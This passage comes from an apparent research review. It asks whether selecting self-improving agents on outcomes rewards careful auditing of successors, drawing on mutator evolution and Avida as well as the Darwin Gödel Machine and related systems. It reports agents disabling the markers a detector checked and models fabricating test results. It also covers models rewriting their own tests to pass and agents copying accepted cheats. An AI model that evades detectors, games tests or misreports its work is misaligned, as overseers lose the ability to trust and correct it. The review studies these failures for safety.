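An agent can also vary its effort. Suppose it can tell in advance which half of its successors contain practically all the defects, perhaps because they involve larger changes, and audits only those carefully. Its average cost falls to 0.015 while its benefit stays close to 0.016, so the benefit is about enough to offset the cost even at *t* = 1. Checks that take little effort and are well aimed therefore survive selection more easily than thorough checks of every successor, if the agent identifies the risky half correctly.

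### Careless lineages that spread with their improvements

A lineage with faulty repair, known as a *mutator*, produces more harmful mutations but also more of the rare helpful ones. If a helpful mutation is valuable enough, its carriers take over the population and the faulty repair gene spreads with it. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*, because the faulty gene contributes nothing to its carriers' success once the helpful mutation exists.

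The best-known case comes from a laboratory experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*. All twelve descend from one strain, reproduce strictly asexually, and have adapted to a sparse diet for more than 73,000 generations, according to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Natali and Rancati (2019) recount in *The Mutator Phenotype* that mutators took over six of the populations, and Liu and Zhang note that those six adapted faster than the others.

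Hitchhiking can happen quickly. Wei and colleagues kept *E. coli* for 1,000 days under five schedules of feeding and dilution. In four populations that received fresh food every ten days, they detected variants with faulty DNA repair after 59 to 99 generations, and these variants raised mutation rates 33- to 158-fold. Populations fed daily or every hundred days showed much smaller changes. They attribute the difference to hitchhiking, which theory predicts will be strongest when conditions fluctuate at an intermediate pace. They note that selection against a mutator is delayed because its harmful mutations take time to accumulate.

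Something similar could happen to agents, since a developer who copies a successful agent copies its skills and its auditing habits together. If a careless lineage finds an improvement worth 10 points, it will beat a careful rival whose habit is worth a net 1.8 points at *t* = 3. Carelessness might make such a discovery more likely, because it frees effort for improvement and lets through unusual successors that a strict auditor would reject. The comparison is imperfect, because faulty DNA repair produces the helpful mutations, whereas a skipped audit only lets more of the existing changes through.

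Sex should interfere with hitchhiking because *recombination* shuffles genes when two organisms mate, so a helpful mutation can end up in offspring that have normal repair. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) tested this in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*. They mixed roughly equal numbers of normal yeast and a mutator whose mutation rate was about 60 times higher, then followed the populations for about 150 generations. In asexual yeast with two copies of each gene, the mutator increased in all ten populations and nearly took over in seven. In sexual yeast, it declined in every population, as the theory predicts.

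However, the mutator also declined in all ten populations of asexual yeast with only one copy of each gene, where recombination played no part. Raynes and colleagues suspect that many of its mutations were severely harmful in these cells but had little effect in cells with a second, intact copy of the gene. Sexual yeast passes through a stage with single copies, which would expose those mutations. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of recombination, but it suggests that hitchhiking also requires something to hide the damage long enough for the improvement to spread.

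A developer can imitate recombination by taking the new code or training data from a careless lineage and giving it to a careful one. This separates the improvement from the habit it arose with. But if parts move freely between lineages, defects move too, and they stop counting against the agent that missed them. This shortens the association time and so weakens selection for careful auditing.

Natali and Rancati describe evidence that mutators lose their advantage once a population has adapted and helpful mutations have become scarce. Some mutator populations then recover accurate copying through new mutations that compensate for the fault or by acquiring a working repair gene from other bacteria. By analogy, careless lineages should do best while improvements are easy to find, and the defects they let through during that time would remain afterwards.

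### When selection favoured too much accuracy

Selection on results can favour carefulness, although hitchhiking might suggest that it generally favours carelessness. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, a computer experiment using Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions, and a program's speed doubled for every rewarded logic function it could perform.

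To find the best mutation rate, the researchers first ran 50 populations at each of 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, for about 15,000 generations. The populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation ended up fittest. Lower rates produced too few improvements, and higher ones ruined too many copies.

Then they let the programs inherit their mutation rates, with small random changes, and started populations at a rate of either 10 or 0.001. In both cases the rates settled far below the best value of 4.6, and those that started at 10 passed it on the way down. Populations with evolving rates ended up far less fit than those held at the best rate. On a scale where each point is a tenfold difference in fitness, populations held at the best rate averaged 14.5, while those with evolving rates averaged 4.6 from the high start and 1.2 from the low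 one.

Head-to-head contests showed why. Programs with the mutation rate that was best in the long term competed against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The mutating programs went extinct in all 50 runs, always in fewer than 40 generations. A harmful mutation handicaps a program immediately, whereas a helpful one may take hundreds of generations to appear, so the mutating programs died out before they could benefit.

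Selection in Avida was short-sighted, but it still favoured accurate copying because errors did immediate harm and accuracy used no extra resources, since a program's mutation rate was simply an inherited number. Auditing uses resources immediately, but its benefit often comes later, so the same short-sightedness would push towards too little checking. Where a defect breaks the successor immediately and the check uses few resources, however, short-sighted selection should favour checking, as it favoured accuracy in Avida.

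Clune and colleagues also found conditions in which selection worked well. Biologists picture the fitness of all possible genomes as a landscape, with peaks for fit genomes and valleys for unfit ones. The researchers built a simpler version of Avida, with genomes of ten positions and a landscape they could design. They switched between two environments every 300 generations so that populations always had something to adapt to. With no valley or a narrow one, evolving mutation rates came close to the best value, and those populations ended slightly fitter than populations held at the best fixed rate. With wide valleys, which programs could cross only through several harmful mutations or many changes at once, evolving rates again fell far too low.

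Another set of contests tested whether waiting was the cause. Programs with a rate of 0.24, the best for one of the wide valleys, competed for 300 generations against programs with a rate of 0.06. When all the programs started on the lower peak, the 0.24 programs won 149 of 250 runs and lost 24, and 77 were undecided. When the researchers placed one 0.24 program on the far side of the valley, so that its group no longer had to wait for a program to cross, the 0.24 programs won 242 runs and lost none.

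Bacteria can also evolve a trait that only helps later, if the situation in which it helps keeps recurring. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates very easily and works as a reversible switch, which let it adapt quickly to each change. A developer who repeatedly exposes lineages of agents to new defects applies similar pressure, because lineages that check carelessly soon do worse.

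Clune and colleagues conclude that engineers who use evolution to design software will often get better results on complicated problems with a high fixed mutation rate than with one that evolves by itself. Likewise, a developer might do better to require a certain amount of checking than to let the agents' scores determine it, though someone would then have to decide how much is enough and make sure it happens.

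### Safeguards that weaken one another

A developer who doubts an agent's audits may add another safeguard behind them, such as an external acceptance test. But the added safeguard can weaken selection for good audits. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, modelled this problem for organisms and illustrated it with eyesight. Glasses make poor natural eyesight matter less, so over many generations natural eyesight may deteriorate even as corrected eyesight improves.

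The model describes a receptor, a protein that should send a signal when the right molecule binds to it but not when similar ones do. The receptor's own discrimination, δ, is how much faster the wrong molecules fall off. The safeguard is a delay, τ, between binding and signalling, which gives wrong molecules time to fall off first. The ratio of correct to false signals is e^(δτ), so increasing either trait improves it. But better discrimination impairs the receptor in other ways, and a longer delay also loses some correct signals. With δ at 1, for example, doubling τ from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 2.7 to 7.4 but cuts the share of correct bindings that produce a signal from 37% to 14%.

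Frank then made false signals more common or more harmful, and compared what happened when only discrimination could evolve in response with what happened when the delay could evolve too. When the delay could also evolve to protect against false signals, discrimination ended up lower, but the receptor as a whole performed better. He gives two reasons for the decline in discrimination. A protected trait brings less benefit, so selection favours a version that uses fewer resources, and selection also removes harmful mutations in it more slowly. He expects the first effect to be larger in most cases.

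Once the protected trait has declined, the organism depends on the safeguard and can't easily lose it. Further safeguards may then accumulate, each allowing the trait and the earlier safeguards to get worse. Frank's argument is mathematical, and he leaves open how much this process has mattered in the history of life. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* reports a similar effect in a computer simulation. When the cells of simulated embryos could correct faults in their own arrangement, these corrections hid defects in the underlying genes from selection, which then did less to improve the genes.

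The effect is large in the running example. Suppose a second check catches 90% of the defects that get past the agent's audit, and the agent's lineage loses nothing when it does. A defect then gets past both checks in 0.02% of generations with the careful auditor and 0.18% with the careless one. The difference shrinks from 0.016 to 0.0016, so careful auditing breaks even at about 19 generations instead of 1.9. At *t* = 3, where it used to have the advantage, it now gains 0.0048 and loses 0.03.

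If selection then replaces the careful auditor with the careless one, defects get through in 0.18% of generations, compared with 0.2% before the second check was added, so the developer is hardly any safer. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a caught defect carries no penalty for the lineage. If the developer heavily penalizes the agent that let each defect through, the second check makes carelessness more visible and can strengthen selection for careful auditing.

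Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that layers of DNA repair interact in this way. Half of their *E. coli* populations started without an important repair system. The researchers had deleted its gene, so evolution could not simply restore it. Mutation rates still fell in several of these populations. In those that went through the harshest daily dilutions, the rate of single-letter mutations dropped by 42% and that of small insertions and deletions by 48%. Evidently the other repair systems could have been better, but selection had not improved them while the deleted system was catching most of the errors. Wei and colleagues explain that selection acts on the total error rate, so an efficient layer weakens selection on the others.

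The evidence is indirect, because the other safeguards improved after the experiment removed one, while Frank's model predicts that they decline when one is added. It also comes from two populations per feeding schedule, and under ten-day feeding the average mutation rate of the damaged strains rose. The populations that improved most had about 23,000 generations to do so. A lineage of agents replaced once a month would take more than 1,900 years to go through that many, although agents that change themselves deliberately might recover lost habits much sooner.

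## Selecting self-improving agents by their own and their descendants' results

Coding agents that rewrite their own software go through generations far faster than once a month. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and chose among them by their scores on programming tasks. This is close to selecting a real lineage on outcomes alone, so it can show which checking habits such selection favours.

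### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead. It starts with one agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, and repeats four steps.

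1. The system picks a parent from an archive of working agents. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and each working child an agent already has reduces its chance, though never to zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to add it.
3. The edited copy attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
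4. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a low score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The language model stays the same, and only the software around it changes. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers had the original agent make every edit, the gains tapered off early, which suggests that later agents had become better at improving agents. The archive also helped by preserving two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that had scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only the top scorer would have dropped both.

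The system therefore selects for agents that solve programming tasks and leave their own editing tools intact. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that agents that score higher are also better at modifying themselves, because self-modification is a programming task. This is plausible for writing an improvement but less so for judging whether the improved agent is sound, which the benchmark does not test.

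The researchers' fixed code, which the agents can't edit, decides whether to accept each new agent; its parent doesn't. A parent can test its edit before finishing, and some did. For example, the change that produced agent 6, an early one, included new tests for its editing tool. But the parent's score comes only from its own attempts at the benchmark, so a defective child doesn't lower it. A working child reduces the parent's chance of producing another, but a child too broken to edit code doesn't. A habit of testing edits can still spread, because working children pass it on to their own children, but only to the extent that it prevents defects that break the editing tools or lower the programming score.

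Selection did favour one kind of checking. The surviving improvements included making several attempts at a task and having a language model pick the best one. This raises the agent's score on that same task immediately, whereas a successor audit benefits a different agent later.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

In an appendix, the same researchers applied the system to a fault that matters for auditing. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had run in 0.001 seconds and all passed, though it had run none. An auditor with this fault would act like the idler but write a report like the checker's.

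The researchers put special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2.

Over 150 iterations, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0 with a partial but real fix. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, and it removed invented tool results from the output when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the model went on inventing results undetected.

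One line of agents reduced the fault, while another defeated the detector and got a higher score. A developer who kept the top scorer would have kept an agent that still made up its tests. The researchers hid the detection code while the agents edited themselves, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it didn't stop the cheating entirely, because the agents could still edit the code that contained the markers.

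### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by their own scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, that these scores are a poor guide to what an agent's descendants will achieve. They distinguish an agent's performance on tasks from its *metaproductivity*, its ability to start a line of successful improvements. A strong agent's code may be hard to improve further, while a mediocre agent may have a feature that later agents build on.

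In biology, a *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* measures this capacity as the expected score of the agent that the search would finally pick from its clade once the whole budget is spent. Nobody can know that score in advance, so the system estimates it by dividing the total number of tasks the clade's members have passed so far by the total number they have attempted.

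Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children pass 20 and 22 of 60. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 30 and 33. A leads by 50% to 40% on the agents' own results, but B leads when the results are pooled over each agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. B's clade passes 87 of 180 tasks, or 48%, and A's passes 72 of 180, or 40%. The system then draws a random value for each agent from a distribution around its pooled pass rate, and the agent with the highest draw produces the next successor. The distribution is narrower the more tests the clade has taken. This method, called Thompson sampling, usually picks agents whose clades have high pass rates but sometimes picks those whose clades have taken few tests.

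Wang and colleagues used finished runs to measure how well the two kinds of score had predicted the best result among an agent's descendants, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect prediction and 0 meaning none. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.444 for that of a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. It was 0.778 for the clade estimate, even though the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate couldn't include the answer. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead is much smaller on SWE-bench, at 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406, but larger on Polyglot.

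All three systems started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks. After at most 800 test attempts, the agent chosen by the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50.0%) for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks, but it used much less computing time (517 processor-hours against 1,231), partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%.

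### Whether the credit reaches auditing

Pooling results over a clade lengthens the association time, which ought to help careful auditors. Two features of the method work against this.

The first is that clade metaproductivity depends on the best descendant. If an ancestor has one brilliant successor, it scores the same whether its other nine are good or ruined, except that ruined ones use up some of the budget. In the formula from the previous section, *s* × *t* × Δ*U*, a longer *t* raises the benefit of catching defects, but a missed defect now does less harm, so *s* falls.

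The pooled estimate counts failures, but the system spends most of its tests on agents that are already doing well. Suppose an ancestor and four children have each passed 30 of 60 tasks, for a clade pass rate of 50%. If a sixth agent is completely broken and fails all 60 of its tasks, the rate drops to 150 out of 360, or 42%. If the system stops testing that agent after five failures, the rate drops only to 150 out of 305, or 49%. Stopping early makes the search efficient but also removes most of the penalty for producing a broken successor.

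The theory behind the method leaves out auditing in another way. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that knew every clade's true metaproductivity could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine, but only under certain assumptions. One is that only the final agent's score counts, so any harm a defective agent does along the way is ignored. Another is that every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget, whether the agent checks its work or hurries. These assumptions are reasonable for a search in a sandbox, but they remove both the benefit of catching a defect early and the effort of looking for it.

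Crediting agents for their descendants' results therefore rewards productive editing, and testing as far as it helps the edits work. It hardly rewards the habit of rejecting bad successors, because the agents reject nothing and every child joins the tree. A defect that doesn't change the programming score, such as a tendency to leak passwords, has no effect on the credit.

Later systems have mostly continued in the same direction. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the archive's records to make better edits. An agent may compare two of its own failures to find a common cause, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task that the first agent failed. With a fixed Qwen model, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The comparisons are a kind of diagnosis, but their purpose is to find the next improvement.

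The system in Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) comes nearer to auditing. A single language model plays text-based games, rewrites the software around itself, and chooses which versions to keep. It can even rewrite its strategy for choosing. But it doesn't control the game scores it relies on, and it improved only where those scores were informative. Progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four games of moderate difficulty, but there was no improvement in one that was beyond the model's ability. The experiment can't separate the model's judgement of its successors from the scores, so it doesn't show whether that judgement is good.

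### Programs that played dead and then passed by luck

A developer might instead screen each successor and delete the bad ones. Charles Ofria did this with self-copying programs, deleting those that tested faster than their parents. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to separate the programs' robustness to mutations from the advantage of performing certain tasks, which made them run and copy themselves faster. As described earlier, the programs evolved to stop copying during the test. They could do this because Ofria always supplied the same inputs, which distinguished the test from normal running.

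He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, so that the programs couldn't tell the two apart. This slowed the increase but didn't stop it. Some programs now performed the speed-up tasks at random, only some of the time. A program that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed the test, it and its descendants could perform the task in the normal environment.

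Repeating the test might not have solved this. A program that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), but one that performs it a tenth of the time would pass all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Stricter screening would therefore have favoured programs that performed the task less often. The method that finally worked was to track copying speeds along each lineage as the population ran and remove any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Programs could no longer benefit from hiding their speed, because copying faster in the population exposed them.

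The lesson applies only partly to auditing. Ofria could measure speed directly wherever it occurred. When an agent skips an audit, the immediate signs are some saved time and a successor that is usually sound anyway, so tracking the lineage would reveal no problem until a defect got through. The randomised programs also show the weakness of occasional inspections. An agent that audits properly nine times out of ten will look careful in most samples, and selection will not penalise the tenth audit if nobody inspects it.

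### Agents that write their own tests

Ofria wrote the test himself, but in many self-improving systems the agent maintains its own tests, since people can't write a new specification after every edit. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far such tests can be trusted. They asked language models to write programs that play Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions the model never saw, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action.

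Seven models each wrote programs to play five games, along with tests to score them. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their model's own tests, yet 15 played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its tests in all five games, but the one for the submarine game Seaquest scored zero and the one for Pong lost by the maximum margin of 21 points. Some models never found a good strategy and wrote tests that failed to detect this. Others found one but later edited it out, and changed their tests to suit the new program.

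Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The hidden games behaved differently from the ones the models could test on, so a test that was accurate for the visible game could still mislead about the hidden one. But a successor also has to work in conditions its auditor hasn't seen, and a model that knew its tests were narrow could have been less confident in them.

Guo and colleagues also give a bound on how well any gate can do if it relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a sound candidate, and β the probability that it accepts one that has got worse. Then

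α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of candidate. It is the largest difference between an observable event's probability for a sound candidate and its probability for a worse one. The bound follows because acceptance is such an event. Its probability is 1 − α for a sound candidate and β for a worse one, so 1 − α − β can't exceed TV.

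That difference, the share of defective successors rejected minus the share of clean ones rejected, is the score that earlier separated the careful auditor from the random rejecter. To score 85 out of 100, an auditor needs evidence with a TV of at least 0.85. If an agent's test results look almost the same for good and bad successors, with a TV of 0.1, it can't score above 10 however carefully it reasons about them, so it needs better tests. The bound doesn't imply that an agent's own evidence is always this poor.

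### Rollback, hidden tests and the auditor's habits

The researchers compared several remedies on the game Breakout:

- *no protection*, where every edit takes effect;
- *only stronger tests*, where the model may not visibly weaken its tests;
- *beating a trivial program*, where the tests must distinguish the new program from a trivial one;
- *rollback on the model's own tests*, where the system restores the last accepted program and tests if the new version fails the model's own gate; and
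- *SEAL*, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, where a hidden test written by the researchers makes that decision.

SEAL runs the new and current programs on games hidden from the model. It accepts the new program unless it scores lower than the current one by more than a set tolerance, and it tells the model only whether it accepted the edit. After a rejection, the old program and tests stay in place.

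The two rules about test quality did worse than no protection for four of the six models. Under these rules, a model could add demanding tests for unimportant situations, or easily beat the trivial program, and still lose skills that its current program already had. SEAL did better than no protection for all six models. In another condition, the system revealed the hidden test's scores after a rejection. This never helped on average, and for five of the six models the final program was worse than under SEAL. That is consistent with what happened when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could see the detection code.

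In that comparison, some conditions got to try more edits than others. In a smaller comparison covering four models, each condition got the same number of proposed edits. The table shows the final Breakout scores. For reference, random play scores 1.7 and a human player scores 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Rollback on the model's own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
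| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

SEAL raised the average by 7.7 points, while rollback based on the model's own tests raised it by 6.2. The programs reached similar peaks in all three conditions, but without protection they then lost an average of 6.9 points by the last round, compared with 0.5 under rollback and 0.4 under SEAL. So most of SEAL's benefit came from being able to return to an earlier version, and a smaller part came from the hidden test.

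Rollback based on the model's own tests was less dependable, though. In the larger comparison, it did worse than no protection for three of the five models that finished, while SEAL did better than no protection for all five. Each figure in that comparison averages only three runs, some of which differed widely.

None of this made the models better judges of their own work. Under SEAL, every model's work still averaged 0.86 or more on the model's own tests. In one longer run, the hidden test accepted two early versions of DeepSeek's program and then rejected the next 19 in a row because they were worse than the one already in use. Guo and colleagues say that SEAL protects the program in use and doesn't try to make the model's reports honest.

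The study can't show what would happen if developers selected agents with such a gate in place, because its language models never changed. But Frank's model of layered safeguards suggests that selection would favor careful auditing less strongly, since the gate would catch many of the defects that would otherwise count against a careless agent.

The gate can also accept a version that turns out to be worse. In the longer run, the second version it accepted scored higher on the hidden test, 14.2 against 12.7, but lower in the final evaluation, 13.8 against 17.6. The tolerance could permit a slow decline, because each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. With a 5% tolerance, ten successive losses of 5% would leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original score.

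### Rejected work that other agents copy

SEAL tests one lineage of programs at a time. When agents share their work, rejected work can still influence other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this, using programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

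Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Explaining the rule for acceptance also had an effect. Of 68 single agents who had an empty record and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. A developer who tells agents that only the visible result counts may therefore encourage cheating before any selection takes place.

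In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, 59 (34%) also cheated. This is far below the rate among agents who saw accepted cheats, but well above the rate among agents working alone. The reviewer and the workers were the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so an agent's good verdicts as a reviewer are weak evidence of how it will behave when it produces a successor.

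Rejection may protect so little because the record still shows code that passes the test, while every honest solution fails. SEAL, by contrast, restores the old program, so the next edit starts from approved code. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. A later correction was also less effective than a refusal at the start. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, the share copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

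For a lineage, it matters whether the habit of cheating survives a handover. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had disappeared. A successor that starts afresh may therefore avoid a bad example that its predecessor would have kept following. Vaid didn't train any of the models, so the experiments don't show whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered training data.

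The results also varied widely between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on a second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which supports the idea behind SEAL. The experiments also show that a gate can keep bad work out of use and still leave it where other agents will learn from it.

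### Unsafe programs that stay in use

A hidden test can also become outdated. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check a user's permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them more efficient. A typical edit made a program remember an earlier permission and check again only when the user's access token changed. Programs edited this way passed every test. The researchers then introduced a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token, and programs that relied on the remembered permission began acting without permission.

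The researchers immediately added the new rule to the tests, so the failure was easy to detect. The outcome then depended on which scores the system used to choose the program to run. Of 48 histories that used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for sampling parents and updating the archive, 22 kept running the same unsafe program while the system ranked programs by their old scores. In all 22, the archive already contained a correct program with a lower old score. When the researchers refreshed the scores, all 48 histories ran correct programs on the original set of tests, and the system switched to an existing repair before any model had written new code.

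In a related comparison of 72 histories, rechecking the programs that served as starting points for new edits left 22 unsafe programs running, as many as with no rechecking. Rechecking the program in use reduced that number to zero on the same tests.

Failures also persisted when the rules stayed the same, because the system keeps the current program whenever it rejects every new one. In 14 cases, the current program had already failed and both proposed replacements failed too. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe. SEAL follows the same policy, which is sensible if the current program is sound. But it would have the same weakness, because it compares a new program with the current one and never checks whether the current one is good enough to run.

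The choice of which program to edit next also mattered. Starting from 42 failed programs, models that kept editing the failed version still had 14 unsafe programs after six generations, compared with one for models that edited the original. The size of the difference depended on the model. An auditor that finds a defect should therefore also consider whether to repair the defective successor or start again from an earlier version, since a verdict of "reject" does not specify which to do.

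These experiments used small programs whose original versions were known to be correct, and they rely on the tests being correct. Even after the scores were refreshed, independent tests with new combinations of events found unsafe behaviour in 3 of the 48 histories. When everything that ran was checked, or when programs were returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, the final programs were all correct and used over 43% less computation than the originals. That figure leaves out the computation used by the checks, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues note can exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly.

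## When rewarding correct verdicts teaches real checking

The self-improving systems described so far scored agents on games and programming tasks, so they rewarded a good audit only to the extent that it raised those scores. A developer who already knows whether a successor is defective can reward the verdict itself, like the garage owner who planted a car with worn brakes. This is still outcome-only training, but the outcome now depends directly on the checks. Experiments on mathematics show that such a reward can teach a model to find errors nobody has pointed out to it.

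### Learning to find faulty steps from verdicts alone

A *process reward model* judges each step of another model's work. Training one usually requires solutions whose steps people or stronger models have marked, which is expensive. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained one without any marked steps, using their method TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision).

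1. The model receives a maths problem and somebody's step-by-step solution.
2. It writes out its reasoning about the solution.
3. It labels each step as valid or invalid, then gives a verdict on the final answer.
4. It earns 1 point if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels never affect the score.

A model often can't tell whether an answer is right without checking the steps, and the method relies on this. In one example, a solution claims that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1, because any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rejected the answer after identifying that the solution had applied the rule backwards. It did this before any training with TIPS, which aims to make such reasoning more common.

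During training, the model judges the same solution several times, and TIPS compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If five of eight attempts reach the correct verdict, the average is 0.625, so those five get an adjustment of +0.375 and the other three get −0.625. Each adjustment applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the reasoning and the step labels. If attempts that find the faulty step reach the correct verdict more often, training will make the model more likely to find faulty steps.

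Fan and colleagues trained models on 3,200 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by accepting every solution. They also trained models on 2,905 records of agents at work and tested how often these models found an agent's first error.

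| Model | Maths solutions (F1), before and after | Agents' work (accuracy, %), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 |

The score of 85.2 is higher than those of GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), which did the task without special training, but lower than that of o1-mini (87.9). The gains on agents' work are much smaller and less consistent. A third model, Qwen3-8B, improved by 17.2 points on one set of agent tasks and got 3.2 points worse on another.

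The trained models might have become better at maths, which would help them recognise wrong answers. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems rather than judge solutions. The resulting model did slightly better than the TIPS version on a 2026 mathematics competition (55.8% against 53.3%), but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The TIPS version had therefore learned something from judging solutions that training on problem-solving did not teach.

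Two human annotators also examined the TIPS-trained Instruct model's work on 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases but explained it accurately in only 38 of those. In cases like the other nine, an auditor would get full credit for finding the defect but might still mislead whoever had to repair it.

Finding faulty steps also turned out to be a different skill from choosing between whole solutions. When the Thinking model picked the best of eight answers to each problem, TIPS raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, while perfect choices would have reached 78.1%. An auditor that gets much better at finding errors may therefore not get much better at choosing among candidate successors.

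Related evidence comes from models that solve problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, rewarding only final answers still improved the models, starting early in training. Such rewards tend to improve reasoning but don't guarantee it, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes clear. Reasoning is causally important if changing it would change the answer, and this distinguishes a model that really checks from one that only appears to.

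### Training without written reasoning

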